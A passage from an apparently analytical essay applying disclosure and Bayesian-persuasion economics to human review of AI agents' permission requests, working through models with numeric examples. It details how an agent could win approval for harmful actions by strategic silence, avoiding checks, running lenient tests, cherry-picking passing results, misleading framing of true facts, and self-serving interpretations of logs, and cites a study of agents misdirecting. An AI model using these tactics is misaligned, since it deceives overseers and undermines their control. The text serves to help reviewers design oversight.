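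When the decision is yes or no, the first condition is easy to meet, since the agent only has to get all its safe actions approved. The main obstacle is splitting, where the best rule approves only some cases of one kind of harm. With a single kind of harm, the rule had to approve 7/12 of the cases. With twelve kinds, it could approve seven kinds entirely and reject the other five. In general, the agent falls short of its commitment payoff by less than the probability of the one kind it would have to split, so the shortfall shrinks toward zero as the kinds of harm become more numerous and each becomes rarer.

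Titova and Zhang show that details irrelevant to safety can also be used to split up the harmful actions. Suppose the log records when the agent started work. If starting times are spread evenly, the statement "either this is safe, or I started in the first 35 minutes of an hour" is true of every safe action and 7/12 of the harmful ones. The statement is unrealistic, but it shows that even with one kind of harm, the agent could reach its commitment payoff if it could make verifiable statements about such details.

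The sceptical equilibrium is still possible. A reviewer who rejects any summary that leaves one of the twelve harms open will earn 0.7. But she has to know all twelve to do this, the condition Milgrom and Roberts put on the decision maker. A project could help by requiring the agent to address each item on a fixed list. Grossman's model gave no reason for such a rule, but its buyers could adjust the price they would pay. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) point out in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that when the receiver has only a few options, voluntary disclosure can leave her much worse off than mandatory disclosure.

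### More than two answers

Giving the reviewer a wider range of responses doesn't necessarily restore unraveling. Ali and colleagues study receivers who can adjust their response by any amount. In their main example, a buyer can prove how much she values a product before a monopolist sets the price. If she proves her exact value, the monopolist charges that amount and she gains nothing, so no buyer has a reason to distinguish herself from the others.

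The same would happen with an agent that asks for a budget and values whatever is left over. If it proved exactly what the task costs, the reviewer would grant that amount, with nothing left over. Ali and colleagues show that if the sender never gains from revealing everything, and two more technical conditions hold, equilibrium can produce almost any payoffs that a reporting rule fixed in advance could. The outcomes range from full disclosure to complete concealment. The approval game doesn't meet the first condition, because an agent with a safe unusual action gains by proving that the action is safe.

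Shishkin and colleagues study receivers with a few options. In their example, a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer buys the product if she expects a quality of at least 1/2, and also buys an add-on if she expects at least 3/4. The seller earns 1 if the buyer buys both and *p* if she buys only the product.

When *p* is 0.5, the seller's best reporting rule groups products above 11/16 with poor ones between 1/4 and 5/16. The average quality of this group is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the add-on. Products between 5/16 and 11/16 form a second group and sell without it. The seller doesn't need commitment to sustain this rule, because even the best product in the second group falls short of 3/4, so proving its quality wouldn't sell the add-on.

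When *p* is 0.6, selling the product alone is more attractive, and the best rule would put some products with a quality above 3/4 in the second group. Sellers of those products would rather prove the quality and sell the add-on too, so the rule works only with commitment. Lack of commitment reduces the seller's profit very little. The groupings that Shishkin and colleagues derive imply an average profit of 0.609 in the seller's best equilibrium and 0.6125 with commitment, compared with 0.4 under full disclosure.

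A third option can help the reviewer much more if it gives agents with safe actions a further reason to prove their actions are safe. One such option is the standing approval in Claude Code's permission prompt, which covers all later commands of the same form. Suppose a reviewer grants it only when her posterior probability that the action is safe is at least 0.95, and the agent values it more than a single approval. A vague summary of a routine action leaves her at 0.9, which is enough only for a single approval. Agents with safe actions therefore prove their actions are safe, only agents with harmful actions stay vague, and the reviewer's expected payoff is again 0.9.

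If there are many kinds of harm, the agent can still leave some unmentioned, as long as the reviewer's posterior stays at 0.95. From the current action alone, she would get at least about 0.71, compared with 0.5 when the agent could get at most a single approval. This depends on the agent having a use for standing approval. An agent that needs to run a command only once has no reason to prove more than a single approval requires.

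## Silence that may be innocent: missing evidence and costly disclosure

An agent that never ran a check has no result to report, so a reviewer who assumes that every unreported result was unfavorable will refuse a lot of honest requests.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back facts such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that this kind of doubt leads to only partial disclosure.

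Take the five quality levels again, and suppose that half of the agents at each level have no proof. Agents that can prove level 5, 4 or 3 still do so, but the unraveling stops there. Silence now comes from every agent without proof, whose average quality is 3, and from agents that could prove level 1 or 2. The average quality behind it is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57.

An agent at level 2 gets more by staying silent than by proving its level. This silence lowers the reviewer's response to agents that have no proof, which would otherwise be 3. Agents at level 2 start to disclose only when more than five sixths of agents have proof, and agents at level 1 never do.

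Jung and Kwon also suggest a way to catch a sender that has been hiding evidence. Say an automated test shows the reviewer that the work has problems, and she now responds to silence with 1.5. An agent that was hiding proof of level 2 will produce it, to show that things aren't as bad as she fears. If it couldn't have obtained the proof in the meantime, she learns that it had the proof all along.

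### Has the agent run the check?

In the approval game, let *q* be the probability that the agent holds proof of its action's status, whether that status is safe or harmful. An agent without proof can't prove that it has none. Assume for now that agents with proof of safety always show it. For the routine action, the reviewer's posterior after silence is

*μ* = 0.9(1 − *q*) / (0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1).

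This is at least 0.8 as long as *q* is at most 5/9, or about 0.556.

| Probability that the agent has proof | Response to silence | Reviewer's payoff | Reviewer's payoff if agents had to disclose what they know | Agent's chance of approval | Agent's chance if it had to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Approve | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | Reject | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
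| 0.8 | Reject | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1 | Reject | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At *q* = 0.5, the agent knows about half of the harmful actions and discloses none of them. The reviewer approves everything and does no better than she would without summaries. She can't fix this by being sceptical, as she could when every agent had proof. Even if every agent that can prove safety does so, the proposals left without proof are safe 82% of the time, so refusing them would leave her worse off on average.

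At *q* = 0.6 she rejects every proposal on which the agent is silent. This stops all the harmful actions, but it also blocks the safe proposals that come without proof, which make up 36% of all proposals, so her payoff rises only from 0.5 to 0.54. A duty to disclose would help the agent here as well, by raising its chance of approval from 54% to 94%.

For the unusual action, the reviewer rejects whenever the agent is silent, at every value of *q*, and earns 0.7*q*. A duty to disclose would not raise her earnings, because she already refuses every action that the agent knows to be harmful and her losses come from missing proof.

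Unlike Dye's managers, AI agents have a log of tool calls that often shows whether a check ran. If it ran and the summary doesn't give the result, missing evidence no longer excuses the silence. A reviewer who looks up only whether the check ran, and rejects summaries that omit the result of one that did, can earn the same 0.7 or 0.74 as she would under a duty to disclose.

This works only if the log is complete. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can drop the early part of the record. A record of any length may leave out earlier losses. An agent that reports its most recent test runs is in a similar position if some of the testing happened in a session the reviewer can't see.

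Such a sender may include some failures. Suppose the runs were, in order, pass, fail, pass, pass. Both the last two runs and the full record have two more passes than failures. Jiang proves that in this case the sender reports the longer record, because senders with shorter histories couldn't have produced it. A failure in the report therefore doesn't show that the agent disclosed it against its own interest.

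### Choosing not to know

So far *q* has been fixed, but an agent usually decides for itself whether to run a check. This matters because, in the table, the agent wins approval every time if the reviewer puts the chance that it has proof at 50%, but only 54% of the time if she puts it at 60%.

Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender that can investigate privately at no cost. If the sender can't prove anything that would improve on the default response, there is an equilibrium in which it learns nothing and says nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for the sender. The routine action fits this description because the reviewer approves it by default, so a check could only turn up a reason to refuse.

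The agent has a reason to investigate the unusual action, since the reviewer rejects it by default. Escudé shows that the reviewer then learns everything the agent finds out, but the agent chooses what to find out. Its best choice is a lenient test that passes every safe action and 7/12 of the harmful ones, which gives the agent the same payoff as the reporting rule it couldn't commit to earlier. The agent reports the result honestly, and the reviewer still earns 0. In a coding session, this might mean running the quick tests and skipping the slow ones that exercise the real database.

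The reviewer does better if she can verify less. Escudé proves that the receiver does best when the only evidence the sender can substantiate is conclusive proof of good news. The lenient test is then useless to the agent, so it runs the conclusive one, and the reviewer gets the full 0.7. This assumes that a conclusive test exists and costs the agent nothing.

### When proof costs something

An agent that certainly has proof may still leave it out if including it is costly. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) introduced models of this kind. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, attributes the cost to competition, since a firm that tells investors about strong demand also tells its rivals.

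For an AI agent, the obstacle to disclosure is more likely to be limited space. A summary has room for only a few facts, so including one means dropping another. If the summary is long, the reviewer may lose patience and put off the decision or stop reading.

Suppose quality can lie anywhere between 1 and 5, all values being equally likely, and proving it costs the agent *c*, measured in the same units as the reviewer's response. Agents above some cut-off *t* will disclose. An agent exactly at the cut-off gets *t* − *c* from proof and (1 + *t*)/2, the average quality of the silent agents, from silence. These are equal when

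*t* = 1 + 2*c*.

When disclosure costs 0.5, the cut-off is 2, so the bottom quarter of agents stay silent and the reviewer responds to them with 1.5. When it costs 2, no agent discloses. Her response to silent agents is right on average, but she can't tell one from another.

The cut-off also depends on how widely quality varies. If quality ranged from 1 to 9, a cost of 0.5 would keep only the bottom eighth from disclosing. In Verrecchia's example, the manager likewise generally discloses more often as the gap between his knowledge and the market's widens, but Verrecchia warns that other reasonable models predict the opposite.

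Jovanovic concluded that markets produce too much disclosure and that governments should subsidize sales made without it. In the example, disclosure costs 0.5 and three quarters of agents disclose, yet the average response is still 3, so the agents as a group are worse off than if none had disclosed. But Jovanovic cautioned that the conclusion seemed to depend on assuming that misrepresentation is impossible. The calculation also understates the value of proof to a reviewer who loses 4 from a harmful approval.

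### One model for both kinds of silence

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that missing evidence and costly disclosure are special cases of one model. Each sender has a cost *c* that only it knows, and discloses if its quality *x*, less the cost, is at least the response *P* that silence gets. In equilibrium *P* is the average quality of the senders that stay silent:

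*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*).

If every sender has the same disclosure cost, the model is Jovanovic and Verrecchia's. If the cost is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest, it is the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, because having no proof has the same effect as having proof that is infinitely costly to disclose.

A reviewer will rarely know which case she faces. Adding a test result to the summary takes an agent almost no effort after a ten-minute task, but after a long one the agent may have to fit it in alongside thirty others.

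A positive cost doesn't always stop the unraveling. With the five separate quality levels and a cost of 0.4, an agent at level 2 nets 1.6 by proving its level. Staying silent along with level 1 would get it only 1.5, so it discloses, and silence again means level 1. Bertomeu and colleagues prove something similar for outcomes with heavy tails, where very bad cases are fairly common. In their example, the outcomes below any given bad outcome are on average one unit worse than it. If disclosure costs less than one unit, every sender would rather disclose than be grouped with the senders below it, and partial silence can't last. So if silence about a command could hide anything up to the loss of a live database, the effort of writing one more sentence is a poor excuse for staying silent.

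At intermediate costs, both outcomes are possible. At a cost of 0.8, the five-level example has one equilibrium where only level 1 is silent and another where levels 1 and 2 are. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the second, which has less disclosure. In the first equilibrium, agents at levels 1 and 2 could propose that the reviewer read silence as "level 1 or 2". Both would gain from this reading and no other agent would, so it would be correct. By this argument, we should expect full unraveling only where partial silence can't be an equilibrium.

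They also fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies whose managers could choose to forecast earnings. The average forecast was 0.21 standard deviations above what analysts expected, which suggests that managers hold back some bad news. But many forecasts were below expectations. If disclosing had a single fixed cost, or if the only obstacle were doubt about which managers had a forecast, there would be a cut-off with no forecasts below it. The estimated cost instead varies widely, with a mean of 1.77 standard deviations and a standard deviation of 4.04. Taken literally, this implies that the cost is negative about a third of the time, meaning that disclosing benefits the manager. They did not measure these costs directly, and the estimates assume that the costs are unrelated to the news. Still, the pattern gives reviewers reason for caution, since an agent that admits one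 failure may have done so because that failure was easy to admit, and it may have left out others.

The burden of disclosure also limits how much a sceptical reviewer can demand. In the earlier example of the unusual action with twelve possible kinds of harm, suppose that ruling out each kind lowers the agent's payoff by 0.12, while approval raises it by 1, so no agent will rule out more than eight. If the reviewer insists on all twelve, every agent stays silent and she earns 0. If she names eight and insists only on those, agents with safe actions comply, but so do agents whose actions cause one of the other four kinds of harm, and she earns 0.7 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.3.

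### Risks the reviewer has never heard of

The reviewer can read silence as bad news only if they know what the agent could have mentioned. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) gives an example with a buyer who knows that a product can be of high or low quality but has never thought about a second feature, which makes a high-quality product better and a low-quality product worse. If she knew about the feature, she would treat silence about it as bad news, and the usual unraveling would follow. Since she doesn't, a seller whose product has the feature tells her about it if the product is high-quality and keeps quiet if it is low-quality. In the second case, she buys as if the product were an ordinary low-quality one. She learns nothing about the feature from the seller's silence because she wasn't expecting to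 hear about it. According to Heifetz and colleagues, experiments by Li and Schipper give this prediction some support.

Now suppose our reviewer has heard of only eleven of the twelve kinds of harm, and that proof is free for the agent. She insists that the agent rule out all eleven, and then feels certain that the action is safe. But she also approves the 2.5% of proposals that do the twelfth kind of harm, so she averages 0.6 instead of 0.7. Each further kind she doesn't know about lowers her average by another 0.1. With seven unknown kinds she averages 0, the same as when the agent left seven known kinds unmentioned. In that earlier case, though, she knew that her posterior was only 0.8 and could have asked for more proof. With eight unknown kinds she averages −0.1, which is worse than rejecting every proposal unread.

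Whether an agent tells its reviewer about a possibility she hasn't considered may depend on whether the agent benefits. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, consider a client who hires a contractor without knowing how widely contractors' costs can vary. Contractors whose costs are higher than she has imagined tell her, because otherwise her offer won't cover those costs. If the costs she hasn't imagined are all lower, no contractor tells her, since the news would only make the contractor's own costs look worse.

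An approval prompt gives an agent little reason to mention a harm the reviewer doesn't know about. In Heifetz and colleagues' example, the seller mentioned the good feature because the buyer would then buy more. An agent with a safe action already has approval once it has ruled out the eleven harms the reviewer knows about, so mentioning a twelfth gains it nothing. An agent whose action would cause the twelfth harm would lose approval by mentioning it. A single mention would teach the reviewer to look for that harm in every later summary, but only an agent with some preference for telling the whole truth would make one, and having to write a slightly longer summary could outweigh that preference.

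## Selective framing: choosing and interpreting true facts

Selective framing means choosing, ordering, grouping or interpreting true facts to raise the chance of approval. An agent that does this can mislead its reviewer without writing a false sentence, even if it mentions every risk she has heard of.

### One request, several true versions

Suppose an agent proposes to delete 40 branches from a shared server, none of which has changed in 90 days. The main branch already contains the work from 38 of them. The other two hold work that exists nowhere else, and one belongs to a colleague. The reviewer would refuse if she knew this. Each summary below is true.

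| Form of framing | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Choice of facts | "Delete 40 branches that nobody has changed for 90 days." |
| Order and emphasis | "Delete 40 old branches. This shortens the branch list, speeds up downloads and leaves the main branch alone. Two branches, one of them a colleague's, hold unmerged work." |
| Level of aggregation | "Delete 40 old branches, 95% of them merged." |
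| Interpretation | "Delete 40 old branches. Two, one of them a colleague's, hold unmerged work, but 90 days without a change suggests that the owners have given up on it." |

"All 40 branches are merged" would be a lie, and the record would contradict it. "Delete 40 old branches; two hold unmerged work, one of them a colleague's" is an honest summary. It leaves out the branch names and dates, but the reviewer would make the same decision from it as from the whole record.

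Selective framing differs from compression in the rule the agent uses to decide what to leave out. An agent is framing selectively if it omits the merge status because the news is bad, but would have reported that all 40 branches were merged. If it never mentions merge status, it is only being terse. A single summary can't show which rule the agent followed, and neither can its length, since the first version in the table is about as short as the honest one.

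If a reviewer stops reading after two lines, putting the bad news third has the same effect as leaving it out, though order makes no difference if she reads every line and weighs it correctly. Reporting only a total also hides which items make it up. "Nine of ten checks passed" can be true even when the failed check is one that every safe action passes, which means the action must be harmful.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) draws a similar line between lying and framing. The agents it tests assign colleagues to tasks on behalf of employees who privately refuse to work with one particular person. It counts a statement as a false claim if the agent's own information contradicts it, and as misdirection if the agent gives a true consideration in place of its real reason. Of 135 open-weight agents that acted on the private preference, 107 made a false claim or misdirected. The setting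 pushed them toward this, since the real reason was confidential and another agent kept asking for an explanation.

A reviewer who checks a summary sentence by sentence catches false claims but misses the framing. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each of an agent's stated reasons against the evidence it cites. Because that score doesn't assess whether the reasons together justify the decision, the paper measures this separately. All four versions of the branch request would pass a claim-by-claim check.

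### Three passes out of ten

Suppose an agent runs ten checks on an unusual action that is safe with probability 0.7. Each check passes with probability 0.9 if the action is safe and 0.6 if it is harmful, independently of the others. The agent has room to show only three results, and it shows three passes.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action is safe than if it is harmful. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A reviewer who thinks the three checks are a random draw uses

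(0.9 / 0.6)³ = 3.375.

Her odds go from 7/3 to 7.875, which is a probability of about 0.89, so she approves.

But the agent picked the three. It could show three passes whenever at least three of the ten checks passed, which is almost certain for a safe action and has probability 0.988 for a harmful one. The correct ratio is therefore

1 / 0.988 ≈ 1.012,

and the posterior is about 0.70. She should reject. The three passes are real, and she could rerun each of them, but nearly every harmful action would have produced three passes too.

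The table gives the reviewer's average payoff under different arrangements. The middle column is the correct probability that the action is safe when every result shown is a pass.

| Results shown for an unusual action | Correct posterior if all are passes | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Three drawn at random | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Three chosen by the agent, which she takes for random | 0.70 | −0.49 |
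| Three chosen by the agent, which she reads correctly | 0.70 | 0 |
| Seven chosen by the agent, which she reads correctly | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Eight chosen by the agent, which she reads correctly | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| All ten | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The misled reviewer does almost as badly as if she approved everything unread. A rule that each summary must contain three test results wouldn't help her, because agents can already supply three good ones. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, make this point about mandatory disclosure in general: it does little when the sender has far more evidence than it has room to show. What does help is more room. They prove that, with the amount of evidence fixed, the receiver learns more as the sender can show more of it. In this example, eight results are nearly as good as ten. (Letting the reviewer pick the checks is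 another remedy, which comes up later.)

To calculate correctly, the reviewer must know that ten checks exist. If she thinks it equally likely that there were only three, her posterior after three passes is 0.77, and she rejects, even if the agent had only three checks and passed them all. Her problem is also harder than that of the investors in Jiang's hedge-fund example, because the agent can drop any result from its summary, whereas the hedge-fund manager could cut only the start of the record.

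Farina and colleagues tested whether people correct for selection by having 414 students play a game. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability, and 45% of the balls in the red urn carried the letter A, against 10% in the yellow one. A sender saw the urn's color and some balls drawn from it, and wanted the receiver to think the urn was red. When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the probability of red at 0.82 on average, which is correct. When the sender had picked an A from fifty balls, receivers put it at 0.64 on average. The correct figure would have been 0.50 if every sender had shown the ball that most favored red.

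So the receivers did discount selected evidence, but not enough. Their error was smaller than it looks, because some senders didn't always show their best evidence. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, even though this earned them less. They made up 17% of senders in one treatment with fifty balls. A model trained to avoid misleading people might resemble them, but training a model only to avoid false statements would not encourage this behavior, because showing the best three of ten balls involves no false statement.

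### When selected evidence still helps

Selection doesn't always leave the reviewer worse informed. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) asked how freely an informed party should be able to choose which facts to disclose. They found that limiting this freedom makes disclosures more informative in some circumstances, but that some freedom is useful in others.

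Selected evidence is useful when good evidence is hard to find. Suppose the agent searches project documents for a note saying that nobody uses a resource any more. Each document contains such a note with probability 0.3 if deleting the resource is safe and 0.05 if it is harmful. The agent can cite only one document, and it cites one with such a note if it finds any.

| Documents searched | Correct posterior after one favourable note | Payoff, reviewer who allows for selection | Payoff, reviewer who doesn't |
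|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.07 |

When the search covers one document, it finds no supporting note for most safe actions, and the reviewer refuses them. With five documents, it finds a note for 83% of safe actions and only 23% of harmful ones. With twenty, it finds a note for most harmful actions too, so citing a note no longer justifies approval.

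Farina and colleagues describe two opposing effects of giving the sender a larger pool of evidence. Senders with bad news can more often find good evidence to show (the imitation effect), but failing to show any becomes a stronger sign of bad news (the revelation effect). Either effect can be stronger at first. In their game with three balls shown, the predicted correlation between the truth and the receiver's guess rises from 0.70 to 0.85 as the pool grows from three balls to ten, then falls to 0.24 at fifty. They prove that the correlation always falls to zero eventually if the evidence can take only a limited number of values, such as pass and fail.

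Measurements on a continuous scale can behave differently, because there is no top mark that everyone eventually reaches. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random results. Suppose an agent times its new code ten times and reports the best run, and each measured speed is the true speed plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The best of ten runs then exaggerates the speed by 1.54 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A reviewer who knows there were ten runs can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than one random run would have given her.

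This works because very lucky runs are rare under normal noise, so the best runs of different programs contain similar amounts of luck. If luck has a longer tail, the best run may reflect mostly luck. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection always harms the evaluator when noise follows an exponential distribution. The best of ten runs then has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a single run. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. Under it, selection shifts the distribution of results upward by a known amount without changing its shape. The evaluator can subtract the shift, so the sender's effort on extra runs brings no benefit.

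Selected evidence is better here only when compared with the same amount of random evidence. The average of all ten runs would have a standard deviation of 0.32, so a reviewer who can get the full set should still ask for it. Di Tillio and colleagues also find that uncertainty about the number of runs tends to hurt the evaluator.

The agent can also choose which of a proposal's merits to show. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models an offer with two attributes, only one of which the sender can show the receiver. A sender that knows the receiver's preferences shows her the attribute she will like better. Suppose a code change is worth the sum of a speed benefit and a reliability benefit, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that rejecting it is worth 1.2 to the reviewer. If the agent shows her a random benefit, she gains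 0.045 on average compared with always rejecting. If it shows her the larger benefit and she knows this, she gains 0.056, because she also learns that the other benefit is smaller. If she saw both, she would gain 0.085.

A reviewer who assumes the larger benefit was chosen at random gains 0.045, no less than if the agent had chosen at random. The selection leads her to approve some bad changes, but also some good ones that she would otherwise have refused. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that, when the distribution is symmetric and middling values are more common than extreme ones, such an unwary receiver benefits from selection if she would reject by default and loses if she would accept by default. Selected merits are therefore more dangerous in requests for routine actions, where the reviewer already leans toward approval. This isn't a general protection for unusual actions, since the unwary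 reviewer lost 0.49 in the case of the ten checks.

### Offering an interpretation

We have assumed so far that the reviewer lacks some of the facts. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study how a sender can persuade a receiver who already has the data. The sender proposes a model, an account of how likely the data would be in each possible state of the world. The receiver compares this model with her own default reading and adopts whichever makes the data more probable, given her prior.

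Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The same numbers apply to an agent whose test failed twice and then passed three times. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking that any pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If one rate governs all five runs, the next run passes with probability 57%. The agent suggests that the first two runs don't count because the environment was still starting up, which raises the probability to 80%. The agent's reading also fits the results better, giving the sequence a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% if one rate governs all five runs. The reviewer therefore adopts the agent's reading, even if the single-rate reading is the true one.

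Suppose the log in the approval game contains a warning. The correct interpretation, which is also the reviewer's default, is that the warning appears for 10% of safe actions and 60% of harmful ones. For an unusual action, the warning appears with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. After seeing it, the reviewer puts the probability that the action is safe at 0.07/0.25 = 0.28, so she would reject the action.

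The agent could write that the warning appears on every run. That interpretation fits the warning perfectly but makes it irrelevant, so she returns to her prior of 0.7 and still rejects the action. A bolder interpretation is that the warning appears whenever the command works on a copy and never when it touches live data. If she takes this to mean that every safe action triggers the warning and no harmful one does, the warning has probability 0.7, well above 0.25. She therefore adopts the interpretation and becomes certain that the action is safe.

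For a routine action, the modest story is enough. Under the default reading, the reviewer's posterior is 0.6 and she would reject, but being told "this appears on every run" returns it to 0.9 and she approves. That explanation makes the record certain, so no other reading can fit the record better. An agent proposing routine actions therefore never has to argue that the evidence is good, because showing that it is normal is enough for approval.

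The reviewer already has the complete log, so more access wouldn't help. She needs to know what the warning means. If she can look it up, she can check the agent's interpretation, and a false one is a lie she can catch. If she can't look it up, the interpretation is cheap talk, and a fully rational reviewer would give it no more weight than any other cheap talk from an agent that always wants approval.

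Schwartzstein and Sunderam model a receiver who can judge stories but can't invent them. She doesn't discount a story for coming from a biased source, and she overlooks that the sender composed it after seeing the data. They argue that people often behave this way, and report that their main results still hold when receivers are somewhat more sceptical. How well this describes people who review AI agents is an empirical question.

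Even this receiver won't believe just anything. In the fuller 2019 working paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam derive a limit on how far interpretation can move her. By Bayes' rule, her posterior under the agent's story is

0.7 × (probability of the record if the action is safe) / (probability of the record overall).

The first probability can't exceed 1, and the second must be at least as high as under her default reading, or she won't adopt the story. Her posterior therefore can't exceed 0.7 divided by the probability of the record under her default reading, so the agent can persuade her more when the record is one she wouldn't have expected. For her posterior to reach 0.8, that probability must be 0.875 or less. If it is 0.95, no story can raise her posterior above 0.74.

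Any particular sequence of two hundred log entries is improbable, so an account constructed in hindsight to explain all of them can easily fit the log better than the true account does. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that more data makes persuasion easier if the data is open to interpretation, and harder if the receiver will read it in only one way. A hundred extra lines of retries and warnings therefore make it easier for the agent to persuade the reviewer, but one line showing that a delete command targeted the live database can be enough to settle what happened.

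The agent can also suggest how to interpret evidence before the reviewer sees it. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a sender that offers interpretations without knowing what evidence the receiver will observe. An agent does this when it writes "expect some connection errors during the migration" in its plan. The warning may be useful, but it also gives the reviewer a reason to ignore errors that should have stopped the work.

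Interpretation can also help. In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide its effect into the benefit of learning the true reading and the effect of moving from that reading to the one the sender prefers. Suppose a reviewer can't read the log at all, so she rejects every unusual action and earns 0. Learning the true reading of the warning would raise her average to 0.15. Under the agent's preferred reading, she approves with or without the warning, and her average falls to −0.5.

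### When framing defeats review

Framing makes review useless when the reviewer would do at least as well by deciding from her prior alone. If she understands how the agent chooses its facts, this happens exactly when no summary she might receive would justify reversing her default decision. Reversing her default on an unusual action requires a summary at least 12/7 (about 1.71) times as likely to come from a safe action as from a harmful one. Three selected passes have a ratio of 1.012, which is too low, but seven have a ratio of 2.58, which is enough.

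To reject a routine action, the reviewer needs a summary that is less than 4/9 as likely to come from a safe action as from a harmful one. When the agent chooses which three of ten results to report, a summary meets that threshold only if the agent can't find three passes. This exposes 1.2% of harmful actions and raises her average from 0.5 to 0.505.

If the reviewer doesn't understand the agent's rule, or adopts the agent's interpretation, she can do worse than if she had relied on her prior alone, because she approves groups of actions whose true probability of being safe is below 0.8. But the framing does harm only if it changes a decision. A reviewer who thinks a routine action has a 0.99 probability of being safe, when the true figure is 0.9, would approve it either way.

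Framing does no harm beyond wasting words when the reviewer would make the same decisions without it. This happens if she counts all ten results in the log herself, if she knows how much the agent exaggerates and can correct for it, or if the record contains a fact that settles the matter and has only one plausible reading. In the branch example, a list of unmerged branches with their owners' names would make all four versions of the request harmless, if she opens it and doesn't accept the agent's suggestion that her colleague has abandoned the work.

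## Reporting rules fixed in advance, and what training rewards

In every game so far, the agent learned the facts and then decided what to write. In Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced, the sender chooses a reporting rule before it knows anything about the case. The receiver sees the rule, and the rule then produces the report whatever the facts turn out to be. Earlier sections used the sender's best payoff under such a rule as a benchmark. Bayesian persuasion may also describe AI agents more directly, because developers settle an agent's behaviour in training, before it handles any particular case.

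### The agent's best rule

A rule for the approval game needs only two summaries, one that recommends the action and one that doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender loses nothing by limiting itself to recommendations that the receiver will follow.

The unusual action is safe with probability 0.7, and the reviewer follows a recommendation only if at least 80% of recommended actions are safe. If the agent recommends a share *A* of its proposals, safe recommended actions must therefore make up at least 0.8*A* of all proposals. Only 0.7 of all proposals are safe, so *A* can't exceed 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

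The agent reaches this limit by recommending every safe action and enough harmful ones to make up the remaining 0.175. It recommends 0.175/0.3 = 7/12 (about 58%) of the harmful actions, as given earlier. The reviewer's average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.175 × 4 = 0, the same as if she rejected everything.

| Share of harmful actions the agent recommends | Posterior after a recommendation | Chance of approval | Reviewer's payoff |
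|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.40 |
| 7/12 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

Under the agent's best rule, the reviewer knows for certain that any action the agent doesn't recommend is harmful, but she would have rejected it anyway. When the agent does recommend an action, she is exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this certainty and indifference hold quite generally. In their courtroom example, the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing, but still convicts 60% of all defendants.

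If the loss from a harmful approval rises from 4 to 99, the reviewer's average is still 0. The agent can then recommend only about 2.4% of its harmful actions, but the greater damage from each approval offsets the smaller number.

For the routine action, the agent's best rule is to recommend everything, so the reviewer gets 0.5, the same as she would get from her prior alone. An agent that picks its own rule therefore doesn't improve her result on either kind of action. The problem is the agent's aim in choosing the rule, since a reviewer who could choose it herself would pick the first row of the table and get 0.7.

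### The same answer as a graph

On a graph of the agent's chance of approval against the reviewer's probability that the action is safe, the line is at 0 for probabilities below 0.8 and at 1 from 0.8 upward. Without a report, the reviewer's probability is 0.7, so the agent's chance of approval is 0.

A reporting rule splits the reviewer's prior of 0.7 into two or more posteriors that average to 0.7, and the agent's payoff is the average of the graph's heights at those posteriors, with the same weights. Full disclosure, for example, splits the prior into posteriors of 0 and 1. The straight line between those two points on the graph has a height of 0.7 at the prior, which is the agent's chance of approval when it reveals everything.

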